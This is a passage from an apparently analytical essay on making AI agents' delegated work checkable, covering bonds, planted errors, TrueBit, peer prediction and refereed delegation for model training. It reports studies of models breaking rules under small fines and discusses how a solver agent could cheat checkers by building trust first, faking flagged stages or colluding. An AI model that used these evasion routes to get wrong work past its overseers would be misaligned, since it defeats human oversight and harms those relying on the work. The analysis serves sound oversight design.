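*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how to motivate a monitor without adding another one. Rahman's 2010 draft gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. Bob has no reason to look if Ann pays him the same whatever he says, and if she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till and pays Bob only if his report matches what she did. Bob then has to count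 the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The payment for reporting a planted failure must be large when planted failures are rare. In the draft's main example, checking costs 1 and μ is the share of normal cases. The monitor receives 1/μ for correctly reporting normal work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting a planted failure. If checking instead costs $4 and 2% of cases are planted, these payments are $4.08 and $200. The method fails if the worker tells the monitor which cases are planted.

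The same idea could make the verifier's bond encourage care even when appeals are unreliable. Suppose later verifiers overturn correct and wrong rulings equally often, so the bond gives verifiers no reason to take care in ordinary disputes. Suppose also that A plants disputes with known answers in 10% of cases and takes the verifier's whole bond whenever it gets one wrong. If verifiers can't recognise the planted disputes, care pays once 0.2 × 0.1 × B_V exceeds $4, so the bond must be more than $200. A must also be able to create realistic disputes and know the right answers.

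### AgentCity's stakes

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy of AI agents with different owners, in which agents write rules as smart contracts, software carries them out and humans judge violations. Their deterrence condition includes the gain from cheating:

P_eff × s_min × slash rate > δ × V_m

P_eff is the probability of detecting a cheat, and s_min is the minimum stake, or bond, that an agent must post. The slash rate is the share of its stake that an agent loses if it is caught cheating. V_m is the value of the whole project, and δ is the share of that value that an agent could capture by subverting one task.

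For work that looks right but has the wrong meaning, Ruan and Zhang assume that human reviewers catch 70–90% of cases and that agents repeating the task catch 33–67%. Their main calculation assumes three such agents, each with a 50% chance of noticing the problem and a 12% chance of being willing to collude, which gives an effective detection probability (P_eff) of 80.5%. An agent caught cheating loses a third of its stake, so the stake must be about 3.76 times the potential gain. For a $100,000 project that an agent could capture entirely, the minimum stake is $376,259, and they recommend tripling it to be safe. If the three agents always made the same mistakes, detection would fall to 48% and the minimum stake would rise to $631,145.

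Even the 80.5% looks too high. The calculation counts a cheat as detected when at least one honest agent notices it and colluders don't have a majority. But the paper describes a vote decided by two of the three agents, so a lone objector would lose. If two agents had to notice, detection would be about 41% and the minimum stake about $738,000. The published figure would better suit a challenge rule, under which one agent's objection opens a dispute.

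The human adjudicators' stakes are also too small for the worst case. On the same project, each of seven adjudicators would stake about $14,300, so Ruan and Zhang put the cost of bribing the necessary five at about $71,000. They consider this sufficient if an attacker would gain less than that. However, they set the agents' stakes for an attacker who could take the full $100,000, and who would therefore profit from paying the bribe.

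Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that no stake can deter cheating that has no chance of detection, and that the stakes in their prototype would deter cheating only for gains of up to about ten cents. Their April 2026 paper describes plans for simulations with up to 1,000 agents but has no results from them because the experiments were still running.

### Whether AI agents respond to stakes

Someone has to fund an AI agent's bond. AgentCity records a human owner for every agent, and the owner bears the loss when the agent cheats. The owner can respond by replacing the agent or paying for more computing time, so the calculations above apply to AI agents much as they do to human firms. But as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge, an owner who is willing to lose the money can keep cheating until someone stops them. If nobody can identify the owner, the owner can lose no more than the bond.

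It is less clear that a penalty affects the agent directly. Developers can build penalties into training, but a bond described in a prompt has to influence a model that is already trained. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt ruled out any payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 for each correct answer, a difference easily explained by chance.

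Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust. That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports, because they set the reasoning effort to "high" wherever it was adjustable and capped the length of every answer. An agent that can choose whether to run another test has more room to adjust its effort. The models also could not receive or spend the promised money.

A bond is more like a threatened loss than a bonus. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts threatening a small Mistral model with losing money made its answers about 4% longer but didn't significantly change its performance. Prompts offering money or threatening punishment slightly lowered performance, although the model reported being more motivated before the task.

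Stating a penalty can reduce compliance when the fine is small and unlikely to be imposed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on choosing office suppliers. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with a required environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a fine, ten of the models obeyed every time. When the prompt also stated that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five of these ten still obeyed every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

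Gemini's response to the small fine makes economic sense, since the expected penalty was less than the $2,400 saving. But it had obeyed perfectly when the prompt mentioned no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. If solvers behave the same way, telling B that it has a small bond and a low risk of a challenge could make it less careful than telling it to do the job properly.

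Evidence of enforcement had a stronger effect. In a version with weaker wording and the small fine, news that another company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. Publicising successful challenges might therefore influence some agents more than raising their bonds. But deadlines could undo the benefit. With the same wording and fine, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less.

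Experiments with economic games give mixed results too. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's average choices in prisoner's dilemmas barely changed when the stakes rose from $50 to $5,000 a point. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Mistral Large betrayed its partner more often as the payoffs grew. The stakes in both experiments were imaginary, and neither tested an agent that could lose a bond.

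Group experiments also suggest that AI agents may respond to punishment, and use it, differently from people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), participants could contribute to a common fund and, in some versions, punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of the AI agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model tested did the opposite. An agent that prefers rewarding to punishing might be reluctant to challenge, even when the bond on offer easily covers its costs.

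## Getting someone to check when errors are rare

Even an agent that responds perfectly to financial incentives may have no reason to check. If B's bond works so well that B's code is always right, D earns nothing from inspecting it and eventually stops. This is the verifier's dilemma, and larger bonds don't solve it.

### Why honesty on both sides is unstable

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem with three conditions: a checker can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes an honest check, and checking costs something. Under these conditions, no system of rewards and penalties has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the solver and the checkers are all honest. (A participant with a pure strategy doesn't randomise. One with a mixed strategy chooses between actions at random, with fixed probabilities.)

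Suppose such an equilibrium existed. The solver is honest, so every careful check ends in a report of "success". A checker who reports "success" without looking receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check. That checker gains by deviating alone, so this is not an equilibrium. The size of the bonds doesn't matter, because the lazy checker's report is true and gives no grounds for slashing the checker's bond.

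Shi and Joo's claim that correctness is a Nash equilibrium of their game runs into this problem. If solvers never make errors, the error probability in the falsification condition is zero, so no bond is large enough to satisfy it. It is also not an equilibrium for B to be honest while nobody checks, if B could gain by cheating unchecked.

The theorem leaves them a way out that works fairly well for now, because honest work by AI agents doesn't always pass an honest check. B, for example, was sincere and still wrote the double refund. If 5% of honest migrations contain a bug that D can find for $20, a $500 bond gives D an expected profit of $5 per inspection, and D will keep checking even though nobody cheats. At an error rate of 3%, D would lose $5 per inspection on average, so the dilemma gets worse as agents make fewer mistakes.

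### When cheating and checking are both random

Mixed strategies can also produce an equilibrium, but one with regular cheating. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running machine-learning models under a challenge rule, and analyses a game between one solver and one checker. Running the model costs either of them c. If the solver is caught cheating, it loses its bond, s, and the checker earns a reward, R. If the cheating goes unnoticed, the solver gains g and the checker suffers a loss, L, from the damage to the system. This leaves out the solver's fee.

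| | Solver cheats | Solver is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker gets R − c, solver loses s | Both lose c |
| Checker doesn't check | Checker loses L, solver gains g | Checker gets 0, solver loses c |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. Checking makes the solver honest, honesty makes the checker lazy, and laziness makes the solver cheat. In the mixed equilibrium, each randomises at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If the solver cheats with probability q, checking earns qR − c and not checking earns −qL. If the checker checks with probability v, cheating earns (1 − v)g − vs and honesty earns −c. Setting each pair equal gives

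q = c/(R + L) and v = (g + c)/(g + s)

(The theorem in the paper misprints the denominator of v, but its proof has the version above.)

Suppose c is $5, R and s are each $500, g is $1,000, and L is zero because the checker is a stranger with nothing to lose. The solver then cheats 1% of the time and the checker checks 67% of the time, so about one result in 300 is both wrong and accepted.

Raising the solver's bond alone makes this worse. If s doubles to $1,000 while the reward stays at $500, the solver still cheats 1% of the time, because q doesn't depend on s. But checking falls to 50%, so one result in 200 is wrong and accepted. Raising the checker's reward reduces cheating. If both the bond and the reward were $1,000, only about one result in 400 would be wrong and accepted. Destroying part of a slashed bond can therefore increase cheating, because it leaves less to reward the checker.

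### TrueBit's planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered two ways to pay checkers. A fee for checking doesn't ensure that anyone checks, and a bounty for finding bugs won't attract people who expect to find none. Their system, TrueBit, therefore offers a bounty and makes sure that there are errors to find.

1. Before bidding for a task, the solver chooses a secret random string and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that commits the solver to the string without revealing it.
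2. The solver runs the task and publishes the hashes of two different answers, one correct and one incorrect.
3. Ethereum's miners add the next block to the chain. The hash of this block, combined with the secret string, determines whether the task has a planted error. On average one task in 1,000 does, and only the solver can tell which.
4. The solver names one of its two hashes as its answer. It must choose the incorrect one if there is a planted error and the correct one otherwise.
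5. Checkers run the task themselves, compare hashes and decide whether to challenge. They submit their decisions in scrambled form so that nobody can copy them.
6. After the challenge window closes, the solver reveals the string. If it had to plant an error, it keeps its bond and reveals the correct answer, and the challengers share a jackpot. Otherwise, any challenge goes to a dispute procedure that narrows the disagreement to a single step.

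The timing prevents the delegator from designing a task that is sure to contain a planted error, and it prevents the solver from volunteering only for tasks that have one.

It is just as important that the solver's string stay secret. A solver who published it early would show everyone that there was no jackpot to win, and could then submit a wrong answer unchecked. A later revision of TrueBit gives half of the solver's bond to whoever reports such a leak and destroys the other half. To deal with a solver who commits to two wrong answers, the revision also has checkers say which of the two they dispute before they know which one the solver has chosen.

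### Why the jackpot halves

If J is the full jackpot for a task, k challengers share a total of J/2^(k−1). With an $8,000 jackpot, one challenger would receive $8,000, two would share $4,000 and three would share $2,000.

The purpose is to stop people from challenging under several names. Suppose there are two challengers and one of them poses as two people. With a fixed $8,000 pot, the impostor's share would rise from $4,000 to $5,333. Under the halving rule it falls from $2,000 to $1,333. In a large crowd, a second identity nearly doubles a person's share of the pot, so the pot has to shrink by at least half with each new challenge. (The paper's step-by-step protocol gives J/2^(k−1) to each challenger instead. That would be a mistake, since a person who added a second identity would lose nothing.)

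The rule requires very large jackpots. Suppose a task costs $5 to check and exactly five checkers check every task. If one task in 1,000 pays a jackpot, each checker must win $5,000 from it to break even. The solver also receives a share, in place of its fee, so the total payout for six shares must be $30,000. A jackpot split six ways pays out only 1/32 of its full value, J, so J must be $960,000. TrueBit also limits the largest jackpot to a third of its reserves, so it would need reserves of nearly $3 million to protect a task that costs $5 to check.

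The running cost is less alarming, since a $30,000 payout on one task in 1,000 averages $30 a task, or 600% of the cost of a $5 task. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that delegators would have to pay a verification tax of 500–5,000%, or $25 to $250 on a $5 task. Their range is wide partly because people may want extra pay for income that arrives so irregularly.

The halving rule also allows sabotage. An attacker can check tasks honestly until it finds a planted error, and then challenge it a hundred times. That wipes out the jackpot for everyone, and the other checkers may leave. Even without sabotage, a checker's income depends on how many others choose the same task. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, regard this unpredictability as the design's main drawback, even though Reitwießner helped to invent the design.

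### Are five checkers enough?

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the chance that a wrong answer escapes every checker. They suppose that the tax can support six checkers per task and that an attacker controls at most a sixth of them, which leaves an average of five honest ones. With n tasks open at once, there are 5n honest checkers, and each picks a task at random. The chance that none of them picks the task with the wrong answer is (1 − 1/n)^(5n), which is less than e^(−5), or 0.7%.

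The estimate assumes that checkers choose independently, that the tax keeps enough of them participating, and that anyone who checks a wrong answer will notice the error. The last assumption is reasonable for TrueBit, where checkers rerun an exact computation, but much less so for software. If each checker independently had only a 50% chance of noticing a bug, the attacker would be caught about 92% of the time. If all the checkers used one model and there was a 20% chance that this model would overlook the bug, the attacker would be caught about 79% of the time, and adding more copies would barely raise that figure.

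Conway and colleagues make a similar but even more favourable calculation. If each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. But this helps only if an honest validator checks the work.

Koch and Reitwießner would drop planted errors. Their version picks two or more solvers at random for each task, splits the fee evenly and opens a dispute if the answers differ. Each solver must also supply evidence, tied to its own secret, that it ran the computation itself. An attacker with a sixth of all solver accounts would control both solvers on at most 2.8% of tasks with two solvers, and all three on less than 0.5% of tasks with three. Three solvers cost at least three times as much as one, which is still cheaper than most of TrueBit's estimated tax range. However, the method compares answers, and two correct migrations of the payments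 library would not match.

### Flags, attention tests, peer prediction and subsidies

Several other schemes ask a checker for something more informative than "success" or "fail", ideally something that nobody can supply without doing the work.

Zhao and colleagues added such a scheme to their spot checks on the training of machine-learning models. They decided against planting invalid training runs because a checker could spot a mostly fake run after looking at a single stage, and a convincing fake would have to consist mostly of real training, which takes a lot of computation. Their solver instead marks some stages with harmless "flags". Training relies on random numbers generated from a starting value, or seed, and the solver trains a flagged stage properly but with one of two alternative seeds. A checker repeats the stage with the normal seed and, if the results differ, tries an alternative.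 The checker earns a reward for naming the right flag and a penalty for naming the wrong one. The scheme needs two kinds of flag because, with only one, a checker could call every mismatch a flag without doing any more work.

If 20% of stages carry flags, the reward for finding one must be more than 11 times the cost of repeating a stage. The scheme also has a gap, because a checker who has ruled out the normal seed and one alternative will avoid the cost of a third run by assuming that the solver used the other alternative. A solver that fakes a stage and declares it flagged therefore has a 50% chance of fooling any one checker.

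Attention tests penalise checkers that can't show they have the answer. In opML's version, the solver first publishes a hash of its result. Each checker then hashes its own address together with the result it computed, and must respond if this hash falls below a threshold. A checker that hasn't computed the result can't tell whether it must respond. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty for failing to, exceeds the cost of running the model.

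Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a simpler test for optimistic rollups. A smart contract occasionally selects one checker, who must quickly supply two values that combine to form the solver's published result. Lee assumes that a diligent checker spends $600 a month, or about $0.14 per ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of periods, or roughly one every two and a half days, would be enough to keep them working. Each checker would face a test about every 25 days. (Lee's figure of 74.7 days doesn't match the other numbers.) The result holds even if a dishonest solver can prevent tests from coinciding with its frauds, because the tests during honest periods keep checkers working.

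Peer prediction is designed to pay checkers when nobody has an answer key, by comparing their reports with each other. *It Takes Two* combines this idea with flags. In its worked example, half of the stages carry flags, and a checker detects a flag half the time. If a checker reports "normal" without looking, there is a 25% chance that the other checker reported a flag. If the checker looked and saw nothing unusual, the chance is 17%. The payments are based on this difference. If repeating a stage costs one unit, two matching reports of "normal" earn each checker 2.1 units, while a checker who reports "normal" loses 7.2 units if the other found a flag. On average, honest checking then makes a profit of about 0.3 units, and reporting "normal" without looking loses about 0.2. This holds as long as fewer than 4.5% of results are dishonest.

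But these figures apply when the other checker is honest. If neither looks and both report "normal", each earns 2.1 units for no work, about seven times the profit from honesty, and neither can gain by changing its report alone. *It Takes Two* proves that the method can withstand a small minority of colluders, but that proof doesn't rule out this second equilibrium. The danger seems real for AI checkers, since copies of one model might all report "normal" without looking or communicating.

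The simplest idea is to pay some agents to look for errors, as Shi and Joo suggest, but a lazy agent could collect the wage without looking. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) recommends hiding the payment in "Easter eggs" that only a proper search would uncover. The average payment per search should at least cover the cost of searching. If one migration in ten contained an egg and each search cost $20, an egg would have to be worth at least $200. Landis also considers having the network check results at random. To deter a solver who could gain $1,000 and has posted a $500 bond, the network would have to check more than two-thirds of all results, so the savings over checking everything would be modest.

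| Method | Main cost | What can go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | TrueBit's tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the task | Wrong answers that no checker happens to pick |
| Flags | Large rewards, plus extra runs to identify each flag | Some faked stages that the solver declares flagged |
| Attention tests | Locked-up deposits, transaction fees and penalties for innocent outages | A checker who copied the answer from someone else |
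| Peer prediction | Several independent checks of each result | Mistakes that the checkers share, or blind agreement |
| Flat subsidies | A wage for every check, whether or not it happens | Checkers who take the money and don't look |
| Easter eggs | Rewards worth at least the cost of every search | Errors in places where an egg-hunter needn't look |

### Planting errors in open-ended work

TrueBit can disguise its planted errors perfectly because checkers see only a hash, so the incorrect answer can be a string of random digits. Checkers can test the hash only by rerunning the task, which exposes every kind of error equally well.

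In the migration, by contrast, D reads B's code directly, so a planted bug must look like a mistake B might have made. Finding it shows only that D can find bugs of that kind. Suppose A creates bugs by deleting lines from working code. D might learn to look for missing lines and win every prize, yet never notice that B's code gives each repeated refund request a new reference number. If D found 95% of planted bugs and 40% of natural ones, A would know only the rate for planted bugs.

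A could make the test more realistic by reusing bugs from earlier migrations, which are real mistakes with known consequences. But experienced checkers might recognise them, and the collection would leave out the bugs nobody caught, which matter most here. A could also have another model invent subtle bugs, but if D ran on a similar model, the two might find the same things subtle.

Harmless flags would be easy to add to software but would prove very little. A could hide an odd variable name in the refund code and ask D to report it, but D could find it with a text search without learning anything about refunds.

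Planting errors is easier in software than in model training. A faulty training stage spoils the stages that follow, but A can alter one line of finished code and restore it after the check. Someone must make sure the line is restored before the code goes live. A must also pay at least as much for natural bugs as for planted ones and reward every bug found, or D will stop reading after the first reward.

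TrueBit's rate of one error in 1,000 would be too low for this kind of work. If an inspection costs $20 and D finds 80% of planted bugs, D needs a $25,000 prize to break even. Planting bugs in 5% of migrations reduces the prize to $500. The average payment per inspection is $20 in both cases, but the smaller prize is easier to fund, and planting more bugs gives A far more evidence about which checkers are good.

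### How often AI agents pay to check

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would spend on checking a teammate. Three copies of a model played a survival game with a fourth, scripted player. Each player held one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escaped when one player submitted all four correct answers. A player could spend one of its four coins to see another player's puzzle and solve it independently. The game eliminated any player who submitted a wrong answer, and it eliminated one at random if nobody submitted in a round. Each survivor's score was the number of coins it had left.

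The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the first column, the models had no memory of earlier games. In the other columns, they remembered earlier games, and the scripted player was either never wrong or wrong only in the first game.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong once, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
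| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when their teammate was reliable. An early mistake by a teammate usually made this cut smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it would with a stranger, while Sonnet's total number of checks hardly changed. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also aimed more of their checks at the player who had failed, while the two Claude models continued to spread theirs across the team.

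The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were four games apart. If this pattern holds elsewhere, occasional clusters of planted errors might keep AI checkers more alert than evenly spaced ones.

More checking didn't produce better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every scenario, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. But hesitation is heavily penalized under Chen's rules. In a challenge game, by contrast, a result becomes final if everyone hesitates, so excessive checking would waste money without blocking the work.

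The experiment was small, and its puzzles were simple sums. Each model played at least 50 separate games without memory, but only five runs with a reliable teammate and ten with each pattern of failures. The models also checked to protect themselves and their coins, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would check for a bounty. It does suggest that capable models may check less as errors become rare, much as the verifier's dilemma predicts. B could exploit this by delivering several good migrations before a bad one. When Chen's scripted player failed twice after three good games, Opus raised its checking from 1.3 to 2.5 per game and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9. Conflicting answers and dead teammates gave those models some chance of noticing the failures. A duplicate refund might produce no such sign until the customer's bank statement arrived.

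## Settling disputes over work that can be rerun exactly

When a checker reports an error, someone has to decide whether the challenge is justified. This is easiest when the task is to run a specified program on specified data, because all honest solvers should get the same answer. Canetti and colleagues showed in 2011 how a referee with very little computing power can settle a disagreement between solvers, a technique called refereed delegation.

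Some of the company's work can be rerun exactly, unlike migrating a payments library. Suppose A asks B to run a program that adds up last month's charges and subtracts the refunds. B reports a total of $81,240, but D runs the same program and gets $81,190.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

B and D began with the same program and data but ended with different totals, so there was a first step after which their numbers differed. At least one of them carried out that step wrongly. A referee that can find the step only has to rerun that one.

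In the *VerSum* version (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), the referee asks both solvers for the state of the computation at the halfway point, meaning everything the program holds in memory. If the states match, the solvers first disagreed in the second half, so the referee asks about the three-quarter point next. Otherwise it asks about the one-quarter point. Each round halves the range left to search, so a program with a million steps takes 20 rounds. Unlike a vote, this search works even if ten solvers give ten different answers, as long as one of them is honest.

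A state can fill gigabytes, so each solver commits to its state by sending a hash instead.

TrueBit shortens the search by having the solver publish several hashes at once. If the program has t steps and the solver publishes c hashes per round, Teutsch and Reitwießner calculate that the search takes log t / log c rounds. For a million steps and c = 10, that is six rounds:

1. B publishes hashes of its state at steps 100,000, 200,000 and so on up to 1,000,000.
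2. D names the first hash that differs from its own, say the one for step 700,000. They therefore agree on the state at step 600,000.
3. B publishes ten hashes for the range between 600,000 and 700,000, and D again names the first mismatch.
4. After six rounds a single step remains, and the referee checks it.

Anyone who misses a deadline loses. Raising c to 100 would cut the search to three rounds but increase the number of hashes from 60 to 300, which matters on a blockchain, where storage is expensive.

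To check the last step, the referee needs a small part of B's memory and proof that B hasn't altered it. A Merkle tree provides the proof. B divides the memory into pieces and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. B publishes the root in each round. To prove later that a piece was in memory, B supplies the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the referee recalculates the path up to the root. Conway and colleagues' opML system uses a tree with 27 levels to cover 4 GB of memory in 32-byte pieces, so a proof for one piece needs only 27 hashes.

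In one example, the disputed step is to subtract a $50 refund from the running total. B loses if its total is the same before and after the step, and D loses if B subtracted the refund correctly.

The procedure would fail if B could find two states with the same hash, because D would accept the hash and B could then show the referee the wrong state. Teutsch and Reitwießner note that accidental matches become more likely in very large tasks, and suggest longer hashes as one remedy.

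Some calculations allow a shorter search. TrueBit's example is multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. Each entry in the result comes from multiplying a row of one matrix item by item with a column of the other and adding up the products. Suppose the row is (2, 3, 4), the column is (5, 1, 2) and the solver says the entry is 23. The challenger names the entry and publishes the running totals 0, 10, 13 and 21. The solver must then point to a mistake in that list. There isn't one, so the challenger wins. If the solver had correctly answered 21 and the challenger had published 0, 10, 14 and 22, the solver could have pointed to the jump from 10 to 14.

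Either way, the referee does at most one multiplication and one addition, plus a few simple comparisons. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in full takes a billion multiplications, which Conway and colleagues say is far more than Ethereum can process in a block.

Solvers have a heavier burden, because they must be able to reproduce any intermediate state. In one of VerSum's applications, a server processes 14 GB of Bitcoin transactions and creates about 365 GB of records to answer questions about its work. The simple machine on which the referee checks a step is also slow, so Conway and colleagues compile each program once for fast hardware and once for the simple machine, and use the slow version only in disputes.

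### How Verde settles disputes over training

Training a neural network involves far more data and computation than these examples. Each training step runs the model on a batch of data, measures the model's errors and adjusts its weights (the numbers it has learned). This step is repeated thousands of times. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training. The delegator gives the same job to two or more solvers, specifying the initial weights, the data and the settings. If the solvers return different models, a referee, who can be the delegator, runs two searches.

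The first search finds the earliest training step where the solvers' results differ. Verde's solvers save checkpoints at intervals and fill in the steps between them only if there is a dispute, because hashing the model after every step would take too long. Hashing a model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor, which would add 17 days to a run of 100,000 steps.

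For example, suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each solver saves 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The referee compares the checkpoints' hashes and finds the first interval that ends in a mismatch. Both solvers rerun those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then rerun the disputed 20 steps, saving a checkpoint at every step. Finally, they rerun the one disputed step for the second search. These reruns repeat 421 steps, or 5.3% of the run. In general, with N checkpoints per level, the solvers repeat 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the run, which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100.

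Saving more checkpoints reduces rerunning but takes more storage. Twenty copies of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights occupy about 640 GB, and a hundred occupy 3.2 TB. These figures, like the paper's estimates, cover only the weights. To restart training from a checkpoint, a solver also needs the optimiser's state, which guides the size of each adjustment. With the common Adam optimiser, this state is twice as large as the weights, so full checkpoints would need about three times as much storage.

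The second search looks inside the disputed training step, which consists of a fixed network of operations such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, the solvers record what it does, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. They send the referee a hash of each record. The referee first confirms that these hashes combine to give the checkpoint hash from the first search, so that nobody can change their story between the two. It then finds the first record that differs and asks both solvers to reveal it. There are three possibilities:

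1. **The structure differs.** One solver may have left out a layer, for example. The referee has the model's specification and can see which version follows it.
2. **An input differs.** If the input came from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks for a Merkle proof, which only the honest solver can provide. If it came from an earlier operation, the solvers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee looks up which input matches it.
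3. **An output differs.** The referee runs the operation, or divides it into smaller operations and continues the search.

Only an output dispute requires the referee to do any of the model's arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

### What one honest solver guarantees

If at least one solver is honest, the referee accepts that solver's result, even if all the others are dishonest and collude. The referee also obtains proof against every solver that gave a different result.

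If all the solvers are dishonest, the delegator ends up with a wrong result. If their results differ, the referee exposes all but one of the solvers and accepts the remaining solver's result. If they all submit the same wrong result, no dispute begins and the referee exposes nobody.

Much therefore depends on how independent the solvers are. Arun and colleagues warn that if solvers rent machines in the same data centre, one intruder could alter all their work.

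They also leave open how to pay the solvers. Verde always runs the job at least twice, while a challenge game pays for one run and must attract an honest checker, which TrueBit tries to do by planting errors.

### Why honest solvers can get different answers

All this assumes that honest solvers produce identical results, but computers often don't when they train or run neural networks. They store most of the numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result.

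*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result, using a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, which the format cannot store. The computer rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many small units, and different GPU models split them differently. In another of the paper's examples, the same short calculation gives 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

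Two honest solvers with different GPUs could therefore end up in a dispute. The referee would trace the dispute to a harmless rounding difference, and one solver would lose its bond.

Arun and colleagues deal with this using RepOps, a software library that always adds the terms of a given sum in the same order but lets the GPU work on many sums at once. This makes the results bitwise reproducible, meaning identical down to the last binary digit. It also leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused, so programs take longer than with NVIDIA's optimised software. The table shows the extra time.

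| Model | GPU | Inference (running the model) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

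Training the 1-billion-parameter model twice with RepOps would therefore take about 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run on A100s, and about 9.5 times as much on T4s. Both figures are far lower than for cryptographic proofs, which take at least 10,000 times as much compute as the original computation.

These comparisons favor RepOps somewhat, because the baseline uses 32-bit numbers. Many developers use 16-bit formats to save time and memory, and they would lose those savings by switching to RepOps. Arun and colleagues argue that their method extends to lower precision, but their implementation supports only 32-bit numbers. The implementation also requires each solver to use a single GPU, which rules out training today's largest models. They expect the same approach to work across many GPUs but left this for later work.

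Badash and colleagues avoid slowing the solver down. They worked out how several types of NVIDIA GPU add and round numbers, and wrote software that reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplication results exactly on an ordinary processor. Their simulator matched the GPUs in every test, including multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. A referee could use it to check a disputed multiplication if it knew which type of GPU the solver had used.

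Another option is to change the arithmetic. Conway and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, and floating-point software that behaves the same on every machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that fixed-point formats change the model's numerical behaviour, but Conway and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to be small.

A delegator could also tolerate small differences. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much each operation's result varies between GPUs and set limits accordingly. A challenger disputes a result that falls outside these limits, and a search narrows the dispute to one operation. The referee first checks the operation against the largest error that rounding could cause. If this doesn't settle the dispute, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured limits, which are 100 to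 1,000 times tighter for language models.

This added only 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B, a language model. Yao and colleagues also simulated attackers who tried to change a model's answer while staying within the limits. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, but up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when only the looser rounding bounds were applied. The measured limits require most of the committee to be honest, so this method gives up the main advantage of refereed delegation.

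### Rerunning a single answer

Producing one answer from a language model takes much less computation than training the model, so verifiers can often rerun the whole computation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) propose different ways to do this.

| Check | When it takes place | What the verifiers compare | If the results don't match |
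|---|---|---|---|
| EigenAI's light audit | When a customer or watchdog requests it | The whole answer, byte by byte | No penalty, but grounds for a full challenge |
| EigenAI's full challenge | After a formal dispute | The whole answer, byte by byte | The solver loses its bond |
| VeriLLM's check | After every answer | Intermediate values, within a tolerance | The solver or a careless verifier loses money |

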